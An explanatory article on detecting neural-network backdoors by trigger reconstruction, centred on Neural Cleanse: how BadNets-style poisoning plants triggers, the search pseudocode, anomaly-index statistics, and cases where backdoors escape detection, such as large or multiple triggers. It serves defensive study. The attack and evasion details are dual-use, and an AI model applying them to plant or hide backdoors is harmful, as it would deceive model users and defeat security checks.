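# Detecting neural-network backdoors by reconstructing the trigger: methods, cost, and use on large models and in real time

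## What a backdoor is and what a scan has to decide

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a few altered pixels or an unusual phrase. On all other inputs, the model works normally. The attacker chooses the trigger and the output it produces. The person who later receives the model knows neither, and may not know that it has a backdoor. One family of detection methods, called trigger inversion, computes a candidate trigger from the model itself. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for image classifiers, which are also the easiest models to use to explain backdoors and scans.

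### Classifiers, activations and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. For MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the classes are the digits 0 to 9. The classifier computes the probabilities from the pixels through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron uses its own weights to take a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that image.

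Training sets the network's weights using images with known labels and a loss function, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

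The same procedure works on pixels. With the weights frozen, one can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and change the image in small steps until the network gives a chosen answer. Trigger inversion adjusts pixels this way, so it normally requires access to the weights.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described a method that later work still uses. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, which is the class the network should output when the trigger is present. They stamp the trigger onto a random share of the training images, change the labels of those images to the target class, and train the network on the mixture. In Wang and colleagues' example, the trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner and the target class is 4, so a 7 or a 5 with the square is labelled "4" in the training set. To get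 a low loss on the whole mixture, the network has to output 4 whenever the square is present and classify the untouched digits correctly, and an ordinary network has enough capacity to do both.

Wang and colleagues trained such a digit reader with a 4 × 4 pixel square as the trigger and a randomly chosen target class. Across their tasks, they poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training inputs. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's output, was 99.90% for the digits. Accuracy on clean images was 98.54%, against 98.88% for the same network trained on clean data, a difference of 34 images in 10,000. A user who has only the backdoored model cannot make this comparison.

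In the original experiments, Gu and colleagues found much the same with an even smaller trigger, a single bright pixel. They trained one model for each of the 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the clean network, and was sometimes slightly lower. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to receive the attacker's label. Most people check a model by testing it on held-out clean images, which would therefore miss the backdoor. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that such a test would catch conventional data poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy.

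An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, tampering with the training code, or editing the weights of a finished model. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, cite an attack that puts a backdoor into a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds. A scan that looked for traces of poisoned training images would miss this attack because it doesn't use any.

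### Universal and label-specific backdoors

The white square works on every digit. A backdoor is universal if its trigger works on inputs of every class, and label-specific if its trigger works only on inputs of one or a few source classes. The road-sign attack of Gu and colleagues has one source class, stop signs. A yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the model classify 90.3% of the stop signs in the test as speed-limit signs. The backdoored model's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the clean model. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

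Restricting a trigger to one source class takes some extra work, because a network may learn to treat the trigger as a mark of the target class on any image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence agency IARPA's backdoor-detection research programme, TrojAI, describes a remedy. The builders of the programme's test models also stamped the trigger onto images of other classes and kept their correct labels, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and source class.

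A scan has more possibilities to search for label-specific backdoors than for universal ones. With ten classes, a universal backdoor has ten possible targets, while a label-specific one has 90 possible ordered pairs of source and target. A search for one pattern that moves every class to the target can also miss a trigger that works only on stop signs. Wang and colleagues foresaw that an attacker might restrict a trigger to evade such a search. Even so, Gao and colleagues noted in 2020 that most attacks and most countermeasures dealt with the universal kind.

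### Why an adversarial example is something else

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it, without tampering with the model itself. The attacker computes the alteration after training, usually for one particular image, and it has little effect when added to a different one. A backdoor trigger works on many images, and the attacker can choose a convenient one before training begins, such as a pair of glasses that anyone can wear in front of a camera.

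The boundary between clean and backdoored models is blurred because a single pattern can also fool a clean model on many different images. Researchers can compute such a pattern, known as a universal adversarial patch, which Gao and colleagues call a "ghost" backdoor. Its appearance depends on the model, so the attacker cannot choose it freely as with a planted backdoor, and its success rate is usually much lower. Ordinary training also leaves similar weak spots. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dog's nose pasted onto pictures of cats, which may be enough to make a clean classifier label them as dogs. A natural trigger is a small pattern that changes a clean model's output although nobody planted it.

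A method that searches for small, effective patterns will also find natural triggers, which makes scanning models difficult. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout their programme, and many of them came from models that were merely bad at telling certain classes apart. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data without some assumption about the attack. Every detector therefore depends on an assumption about how planted triggers differ from natural ones. Neural Cleanse assumes that a planted trigger is unusually small.

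### What the person scanning has to work with

Gu and colleagues imagined two customers. One sends training data to an outside firm and gets back a trained network. The other downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it to their own task. Both accept the model if it is accurate enough on held-out images. Adapting the model does not reliably remove a backdoor. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored US road-sign model on clean Swedish signs, the new model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger.

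Trigger inversion usually assumes that the person scanning is a customer who has downloaded the model. They have its architecture, all its weights, and a computer with a graphics processor. They do not have the training data or any input that carries the trigger, and they do not know what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, calls this a grey-box setting, meaning that the person can do more than send inputs and read outputs but does not fully know how the model was made.

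The number of clean images the person has varies by method. Wang and colleagues used the full training set in their experiments, but report that test images work about as well. Shen and colleagues allow fewer than 20 clean images per class. Yu and colleagues allow no clean images and no substitutes from elsewhere. Abad and colleagues call a small trusted set of clean images a standard assumption in the literature. That assumption is reasonable for road signs, which anybody can photograph, but much less so for medical scans or a company's private face database.

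Some researchers also assume less access to the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) concerns language models downloaded from public repositories, but assumes the defender can only enter inputs and read the replies. This restriction seems unnecessary for downloaded models, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights. It does fit a customer who rents a model through a web service. Without the weights, the defender cannot compute gradients directly, and so cannot use the usual form of trigger inversion.

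Wang and colleagues also assume that most classes are uninfected, reasoning that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will not risk planting many backdoors in one model. Their method compares classes with one another, so it needs most of them to be uninfected.

### The questions a scan may answer

"Is there a backdoor?" can mean several things, and a method may be good at one of them and useless for another.

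1. Is this model backdoored?
2. If so, which class is the target?
3. Does this particular input carry a trigger?

Someone who can replace a suspect model only needs to know whether it has a backdoor. Someone who has to repair the model, or judge how dangerous it is, also needs to know the target class. For example, a backdoor that turns other signs into stop signs causes traffic jams, whereas one that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs causes collisions. A scan can be right about whether a model has a backdoor but imprecise about the target. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues correctly detected the backdoor and flagged the true target, but they also flagged 23 classes that were not targets.

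A model scan runs offline, before deployment, and can take hours. A check on a single input runs while the system is in use and must finish before the system acts on the answer. The input check has an advantage because, as Shen and colleagues observe, runtime methods work on inputs that contain the trigger, whereas a model scan must work without any such input. Some attacks could also be caught only at runtime. Gao and colleagues describe attackers who flip bits of the weights in a server's memory after deployment, when an offline scan of the original file has already found no backdoor.

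Trigger inversion mainly addresses the two questions about the model. It can also help indirectly with the question about inputs, because a recovered trigger shows which neurons respond to it, and a filter can then monitor those neurons.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each model a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a model counts as backdoored. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. For a detector that checks inputs, these rates are the shares of triggered and clean inputs that it flags.

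Suppose a detector gives four backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean models the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four backdoored models and one of the five clean ones. The true-positive rate is therefore 75% and the false-positive rate 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the last backdoored model but also flags a second clean one, which raises the false-positive rate to 40%.

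ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly picked backdoored model scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model. The backdoored models at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all five clean models, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an ROC-AUC of 0.85.

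The TrojAI programme at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which treats the score as a probability. If a detector gives a clean model the probability *p* of being backdoored, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), which is about 2.3 for *p* = 0.9 and 6.9 for *p* = 0.999, and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Reese and colleagues recount that teams spent much of their time calibrating probabilities and learned to clip extreme values, although their detectors already separated clean models from backdoored ones fairly well. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. However, even when a detector has a good ROC-AUC, the user still has to find a threshold, which may be the hard part on a new kind of model.

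How far to believe an alarm also depends on how common backdoors are, which the rates don't measure. Yu and colleagues tested their detector, which feeds random noise into the model's final layers, on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models. It reached a true-positive rate of 99.03% and a false-positive rate of 2.11%. Even with rates this good, a scan of 100,000 models of which 100 are backdoored would find 99 of them and also flag about 2,100 clean models, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be genuine. Input checks involve even larger volumes. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would stop 10,000 legitimate inputs a day on a service that receives a million.

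## Reconstructing the smallest trigger for each class

### A backdoor as a shortcut

In the backdoored digit reader, the white square turns any digit into a 4 by overwriting only 16 pixels. In a clean model, a fixed pattern that turns every 0, 1 and 7 into a 4 has to be much larger, because it must outweigh strokes that differ from image to image. Wang and colleagues built Neural Cleanse on this difference. For each class, the method computes the smallest pattern that pushes inputs from all the other classes into that class, then compares the sizes of these patterns.

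They picture a classifier as dividing a space into regions, one for each class. In a clean model, an image of a 7 has to move a long way to reach the region of the 4s. Poisoned training adds a new direction to the space, the presence of the white square, and a short move in that direction takes any image into the region of the 4s. Let δ(*t*) be the smallest change that sends every input to class *t*, and let |*T*| be the size of the trigger. The trigger is itself a change that sends every input to *t*, so

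δ(*t*) ≤ |*T*|.

This holds for any trigger that works on every input. Detection also requires |*T*| to be much smaller than δ(*i*) for every uninfected class *i*, but no theorem guarantees this. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice. The requirement can fail if the attacker uses a large trigger or an uninfected class has a small natural trigger.

### The stamping formula and the objective

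To search for a pattern with gradients, Wang and colleagues write the act of stamping a trigger onto an image as a formula:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

Here *x* is the clean image, *x*′ is the stamped image, and Δ is the pattern, which has a colour for every pixel. The mask *m* has a value for every pixel, from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. For example, if a pixel has brightness 40 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the pattern has 240 there, a mask value of 0.5 gives 140. The attacker's white square needs only zeros and ones, but the search allows fractions so that it can change the mask in small steps.

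For a candidate target class *y*ₜ, the search then minimises, over *m* and Δ,

ℓ(*y*ₜ, *f*(*x*′)) + λ · |*m*|

across the available clean images. The frozen model *f* returns the class probabilities. The classification loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *y*ₜ. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The second term contains |*m*|, the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values and serves as the size of the trigger. Twelve fully overwritten pixels have size 12, and so do 24 half-overwritten ones. The weight λ sets the price of size. At λ = 0.001, overwriting 1,000 pixels costs as much as letting the probability of the target class fall from 100% to 37%.

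The L1 norm pushes every mask value down with the same force, so pixels that contribute little go to zero. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, pushes small values down only weakly and tends to leave faint values spread across the image. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's open-source implementation of Neural Cleanse, in *art.defences.transformer.poisoning*, uses the L2 norm by default, so a user who wants the published method has to set the norm to 1.

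### The search for one class

The paper gives few settings, but most of them are in Wang's *visualizer.py* (2018), the code for the search. Adjusting *m* and Δ directly by gradient steps could push them outside their permitted ranges, so the code adjusts unbounded variables and passes them through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. It then rescales the results to 0–1 for the mask and 0–255 for the colours.

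The weight λ starts at zero, so the search first looks for any pattern that works, however large. Once the model has assigned at least 99% of the stamped images to the target class for ten steps in a row, the code sets λ to a small starting value. After every further ten successful steps in a row, it multiplies λ by 1.5, which shrinks the mask. After ten steps in a row below 99%, it divides λ by 1.5^1.5, or about 1.84, so that the pattern can become effective again. (A comment in the code wrongly gives the divisor as the square root of 1.5.) Throughout, the code keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99%.

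```
reconstruct(model, images, target, start_mask, start_pattern):
    u, v = unbounded versions of start_mask, start_pattern
    lambda = 0
    best = none

    repeat up to max_steps:
        for each batch x of clean images:
            m = (tanh(u) + 1) / 2
            p = 255 * (tanh(v) + 1) / 2
            x_new = (1 - m) * x + m * p
            loss = cross_entropy(model(x_new), target) + lambda * sum(m)
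            update u and v with one Adam step on loss

        success = share of stamped images classified as target
        if success >= 0.99 and sum(m) < size of best:
            best = (m, p)

        if lambda has gone both up and down, and in each of the
           last 20 steps best shrank by no more than 1%:
            stop

        after 10 steps in a row with success >= 0.99:
            lambda = small start value if lambda is 0, else 1.5 * lambda
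        after 10 steps in a row with success < 0.99:
            lambda = lambda / 1.84

    return best, or the last (m, p) if nothing reached 0.99
```

Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step length for each variable using running averages of its recent gradients. The code gives more weight to the latest gradients than Adam's usual settings do, so the search reacts faster when λ changes. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses up to 1,000 steps, a first non-zero λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, and waits five steps instead of ten before it changes λ.

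The scan runs this search once for every class and passes the resulting sizes to an outlier test. Even clean classes get a size, because a large enough pattern will nearly always work. When no pattern reaches a 99% success rate, the code returns the last mask it tried. That mask's size is not comparable with the others, so whoever runs the scan should check each candidate's success rate before comparing sizes.

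### Where the search can go wrong

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, the search must adjust 50,176 mask values and 150,528 colour values. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, call this enormous search space a major challenge for trigger inversion. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the smallest pattern, and when it doesn't, the reported size is too large. This does little harm for a clean class, but it may make the attacker's target class look like all the others, so that the scan misses the backdoor.

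The product *m* · Δ in the stamping formula makes such failures more likely. At each pixel, the gradient for the pattern contains the factor *m*, and the gradient for the mask contains the factor Δ − *x*. Where the mask is close to zero, the pattern's gradient is therefore also close to zero and gives almost no information about which colour would help. The mask's gradient is close to zero where the pattern nearly matches the image. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, attribute the many local optima of Neural Cleanse (solutions that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere) to this coupling.

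The researchers ran the search ten times on a clean model for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, to find a pattern that makes the model classify planes as dogs. A large share of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. One reconstructed trigger altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of the test images. When they removed its faintest pixels, its success rate began to fall quickly at around 150 remaining pixels, which means that many of the faint changes contributed to its success.

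Tao and colleagues' own method does not use a mask. It gives each colour value one variable for brightening and one for darkening, and passes both through curves that are nearly flat around zero change, so most pixels end up unchanged. For planes and dogs, it found a trigger of 39 pixels with 83% success. On two backdoored models from the TrojAI programme, its triggers altered 86 and 351 pixels, compared with 381 and 616 for Neural Cleanse. These counts somewhat exaggerate the advantage for scanning, because Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask values, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.05 counts as only a twentieth of a pixel. Adding the search to Shen and colleagues' K-Arm scanner raised its accuracy on 300 TrojAI models by 2%, from close to 90%.

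The search has many local optima, so its result depends on where it starts. Wang's code lets the user choose the initial mask and pattern. Starting the mask at exactly 0 or 1 is a poor choice because the gradient almost vanishes at the flat ends of the tanh curve. Running the search from several random starts and keeping the smallest successful trigger reduces the risk of ending at a poor local optimum, but takes proportionately longer. Hu and colleagues add terms to the objective that favour candidates that differ from those already found and candidates that form few connected pieces. The second preference helps find a sticker but would make a trigger scattered over the image harder to find.

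**The number of clean images.** Wang and colleagues used test images in place of the training set, but they still used many, 5,000 for the digits. With far fewer images, the reconstructed trigger can fit those particular images and fail on others. Tao and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse 50 images of one class from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and required the trigger to succeed on 90% of them. Over eight pairs of source and target classes in a clean model, the triggers succeeded on only 42% of unseen images from the same source class, although they altered about half of all pixels. Triggers from Tao and colleagues' own method succeeded on 62%.

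*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) introduces *SmoothInv*, which reconstructs a trigger from just one clean image, without a mask or a size penalty. The result closely resembles the planted trigger. SmoothInv optimises against a smoothed version of the model, which averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the image. This averaging makes faint changes that depend on one exact image much less useful.

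Wang and colleagues report that detection is not sensitive to the 99% success threshold, and Tao and colleagues use 90%. The threshold matters more when there are few images. With 50 images, a trigger must work on all 50 to reach 99%, because 49 out of 50 is only 98%. One unusual or mislabelled photograph can then make the trigger for a class much larger.

**One mask value per pixel or per colour.** Neural Cleanse uses one mask value for all three colour channels of a pixel, which suits a sticker because it covers all three. Separate values would triple the number of mask variables and let the search find small changes in a single colour that no sticker would produce. Tao and colleagues let the channels change separately but penalise each pixel only for its most altered channel, so smaller changes to the other two add no penalty. Wang's code can also assign one mask value to a whole block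 of pixels, which makes the search smaller but blurs the trigger's outline.

Some models expect pixel values from 0 to 255, others from 0 to 1 or with an average colour subtracted. The code stamps the trigger on the 0–255 scale and then converts the image to the model's scale. If the conversion is wrong, the search runs on images unlike any the model was trained on, and the trigger sizes it reports mean little.

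### How closely the result matches the planted trigger

Wang and colleagues compared planted and reconstructed triggers in six backdoored models. They had trained four of the models with the BadNets method, using a white square in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. The other two, both face-recognition models, came from Liu and colleagues, who published the Trojan Attack method in 2018. Trojan Attack selects certain neurons inside a trained model, computes a trigger that strongly activates them, and retrains the model to connect those neurons with the target class.

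| Model | Attack | Planted size | Reconstructed size | Share of planted size | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | BadNets | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB, road signs | BadNets | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | BadNets | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig, faces | BadNets | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square, faces | Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.10 |
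| Trojan Watermark, faces | Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.12 |

The sizes are L1 norms of the masks. For the last column, the researchers listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that each trigger affects most, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. A value of 1 would mean that the two lists are identical.

In all four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the planted white square. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour models many of the rest were not white. Wang and colleagues say that the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes pixels the backdoor does not need. The smaller patterns were no less effective. Every reconstructed trigger had an attack success rate above 97.5%, and the lowest rate for a planted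 trigger was 97.0%.

The reconstructed triggers for the two Trojan Attack models matched the planted ones much less closely, and Wang and colleagues label them "not similar". They appeared in other parts of the image and were about an eleventh of the planted size for one model and a sixth for the other. Wang and colleagues explain that retraining around a few chosen neurons also disturbs others, so a wide range of patterns can activate the backdoor. The search returns the smallest of these patterns that it finds, which is much smaller than the attacker's trigger.

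A different kind of mismatch occurs when the search produces an image of the target class itself, since a picture of an aeroplane can also make a classifier answer "airplane". *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports such a case on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse produced something close to a real aeroplane for a class that nobody had poisoned, and the pattern almost always made the model answer "airplane". The proposed remedy is to repair the model first, then search for a pattern that changes the original model's answer but not the repaired model's, as a planted trigger should. This should exclude an aeroplane, which would change both answers.

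The same can happen in backdoored models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, found that Neural Cleanse tends to draw a face instead of the trigger on face-recognition models. The good match on PubFig above was for a different attack. Wang and colleagues kept their square away from the face, whereas the newer tests include CASSOCK, which lays a coloured square over the face, and HCB, which uses a smile as the trigger.

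### What a mismatched trigger is good for

The outlier test uses only the size of each reconstructed trigger, so the pattern need not look like the attacker's. Any small pattern that activates the backdoor makes the target class stand out, and a smaller one makes it stand out more. Wang and colleagues detected both Trojan Attack models this way. Even in Sun and colleagues' tests on faces, Neural Cleanse identified 95% of the poisoned classes under CASSOCK and 72% under HCB.

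The mismatch matters more to someone who wants to know what the attacker's trigger looks like. A guard given the reconstruction from Trojan Square would look for a small mark in the wrong part of the picture. The reconstruction is also less useful for finding the neurons behind the backdoor. Wang and colleagues built an input filter based on these neurons and set it to stop 5% of clean images. It missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in each BadNets model, but 4.3% in one Trojan Attack model and 28.5% in the other.

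Pruning, which sets the outputs of suspect neurons to zero, had the same problem. On the road-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. On Trojan Square, pruning the same share reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. Someone who tested this repair with only the reconstructed trigger would wrongly conclude that it had largely worked.

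Wang and colleagues had better results with unlearning, in which they briefly retrained the model on images that carried the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels. The attacker's trigger then succeeded on at most 6.7% of images in all six models. In the BadNets models, most of the improvement came from the reconstructed trigger, since the same retraining on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93%. In the Trojan Attack models, retraining on clean images alone lowered the rate to 10.9% and 0%, so these two results provide little evidence about whether a mismatched trigger helps.

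Researchers still disagree about how accurately a trigger must be reconstructed to repair a model. Sun and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw little reason to reconstruct triggers exactly, because unlearning brings the attack success rate below 30% even with random images as triggers, provided the target class is known. They argue for precision, reporting that more accurate reconstructions were associated with better repairs across six combinations of dataset and attack. This evidence is weak because the two poorest reconstructions and the two weakest repairs all come from one attack, a striped pattern over the entire image, which may simply be harder to remove. Even for that attack, the success rate after repair was below 3%.

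A reconstruction that closely matches one trigger can still leave others in place. Reese and colleagues list multiple triggers for the same target class among the cases where trigger inversion struggles. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a road-sign model, each a white square in a different position and all with the same target class. A single run found and removed only one. They repeated the scan and repair on the patched model, and after three rounds each of the nine triggers succeeded on fewer than 5% of images.

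## Testing whether one class stands out

After the search has produced a trigger size for every class, the person scanning must decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. A fixed limit in pixels is hard to set because trigger sizes depend on image resolution and on how different the classes look. Shen and colleagues use fixed limits of 300 pixels for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet models, but they had models already known to be clean or backdoored on which to test different limits. Wang and colleagues assume no such models are available, so they compare each class with the other classes in the same model.

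### The anomaly index

The obvious way to find an outlier is to count how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. However, an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which partly hides it. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. They take the median of the trigger sizes, compute each size's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is then

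|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 lets the index be read as an approximate number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives the standard deviation.

Suppose a scan of a ten-class model gives the sizes in the first row below. The median is 79, halfway between 78 and 80. The median distance from 79 is 7.5, halfway between 6 and 9, and 7.5 × 1.4826 is about 11.1.

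| Trigger size | 15 | 62 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 80 | 83 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from median | 64 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Anomaly index | 5.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its anomaly index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Here, only the class with a trigger size of 15 meets both conditions. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would also flag this class, which lies 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. But if the attacker had also infected the class at 62 and brought its trigger size down to 15, both classes would lie only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, and that test would miss them. The anomaly index would be 5.8 for both, so Wang and colleagues' test would still flag them.

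If the 15 were 60 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would fall to 19/11.1, or about 1.7, and the scan would pass the model as clean. The backdoor's trigger would still be the smallest of the ten, and the backdoor might work as well as before.

The index is unreliable with few classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that it is useless with two. The median is then halfway between the two sizes, so both distances are equal and the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. With three classes, the index can be misleadingly high because the MAD is the distance from the middle size to its nearer neighbour. For example, sizes of 60, 80 and 82 give the smallest class an index of 6.7 only because the other two happen to be close together.

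### What the original tests found

Wang and colleagues computed the index for their six backdoored models and the clean originals. The smallest trigger had an index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one, so the threshold of 2 separated them. They also replaced the white square in the four BadNets models with a square of randomly coloured pixels, and the scan again detected all four.

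It was less precise about the target class. In four of the six models, it flagged only the target. In Trojan Square it also flagged one clean class, and in the 1,283-class YouTube Face model the 23 already mentioned. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem in practice, because these classes really are easier to attack than the rest and the user benefits from the warning. They also found that unlearning the extra triggers as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is a fair answer for someone who already knows that the model has a backdoor and wants to repair it, but if the model were clean, flagging 23 classes would wrongly indicate that it had one.

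### Why a threshold of 2 fails with many classes

If the values for clean classes are normally distributed, about 95% lie within two standard deviations of the median and about 2.3% lie further below it. An index threshold of 2 therefore gives each clean class about a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, and every additional class adds another chance. This supports a weaker conclusion than Wang and colleagues' statement that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier.

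The table assumes that the trigger sizes for clean classes are normally distributed and independent. The last column gives the threshold that would keep the chance of any false alarm in a clean model at 5%. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of classes.

| Classes | Clean classes flagged at 2, on average | Chance of at least one | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
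| 10 | 0.2 | 21% | 2.58 |
| 43 | 1.0 | 63% | 3.05 |
| 1,000 | 23 | almost 100% | 3.89 |
| 1,283 | 29 | almost 100% | 3.95 |

For a model with 1,000 classes, the threshold should therefore be about 3.9. Two results fit the calculation. The 23 clean classes flagged in the YouTube Face model are not far from the expected 29. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports results for 10 clean road-sign models, each with 43 classes and built on the compact MobileNet architecture. A threshold of 2 flagged 6 of the 10, close to the expected 63%.

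A stricter threshold can also miss the backdoor. The target class of the YouTube Face model had an index of 3.91, just under the corrected threshold of 3.95. Its trigger was the smallest in the model, so the correction would have cleared it along with all 23 clean classes.

The normality assumption is also doubtful. The clean YouTube Face model has 1,283 classes too, and the calculation predicts that 29 of them would have triggers small enough to reach an index of 2, but none did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trigger sizes are never negative and that their distribution is asymmetric. They cite later work showing that the MAD also works for asymmetric distributions, but the 2.3% depends on the shape of the lower tail, which the MAD does not measure.

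Because a trigger's size cannot be below zero, its index cannot exceed median/(1.4826 × MAD). If the MAD is more than about 34% of the median, no class can reach an index of 2. If the clean classes vary so much that the MAD is more than about 17% of the median, no class can reach 3.89, so the corrected test can never raise an alarm. Anyone who runs a scan can quickly check this from the list of trigger sizes.

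### Replacing the threshold with a p-value

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) introduced a test that adjusts for the number of comparisons and does not assume a normal distribution. It uses the reciprocal of each size, so that suspiciously small triggers become large values, and fits a Gamma distribution to them, a skewed curve that allows only positive values. It then asks how probable it is that the largest value in a clean model would be at least as large as the one observed. The original version compares all pairs of source and target classes. *L-RED* (2020) uses one value per class, as Neural Cleanse does, and computes

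*p* = 1 − *G*(*r*)^*K*,

where *K* is the number of classes, *r* is the largest reciprocal, and *G*(*r*) is the probability that a clean class has a smaller one. Suppose only one clean class in 1,000 would have a trigger as small as the smallest one found, so that *G*(*r*) is 0.999. With ten classes, *p* is about 1%, which is good evidence of a backdoor. With 1,000 classes, *p* is 63%, which is no evidence at all.

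The fitted curve should describe only clean classes, but nobody knows in advance which those are. *L-RED* leaves out the largest value before fitting. The 2019 method leaves out more, because a universal backdoor produces a small trigger for all *K* − 1 pairs with the same target. Some of the omitted pairs may be clean, so it also corrects the fit for the omission; otherwise large clean values would look rarer than they are. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021), which concerns models that recognise three-dimensional shapes, warns that leaving out only one value can bias the curve when several are abnormal.

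*CSO-LLM* (2026) applies a version of this test to language models, but switches to a fixed threshold when there are too few classes to fit a curve. With many classes, the tail of the curve is hard to estimate. To keep false alarms at 5% for 1,000 classes, the curve must be accurate for sizes that occur once in 20,000 clean classes, but a scan provides only 1,000 sizes to fit it. A Gamma distribution is a more sensible guess than a normal one, but both extrapolate beyond the observed sizes.

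*Pick your Poison* searches for a pattern that works on the original model but not on a repaired copy. It scores each class by the difference between the pattern's success rates on the two models, instead of comparing pattern sizes. This score also works for a model with two classes and is easier to interpret than an anomaly index, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

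### Backdoors that do not stand out

**Large triggers.** Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in their road-sign model from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, and the reconstructed trigger grew with it. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger was similar in size to those of the clean classes, and the index fell below 2. Changing 15 to 60 in the worked example has the same effect, and no size in the list stands out.

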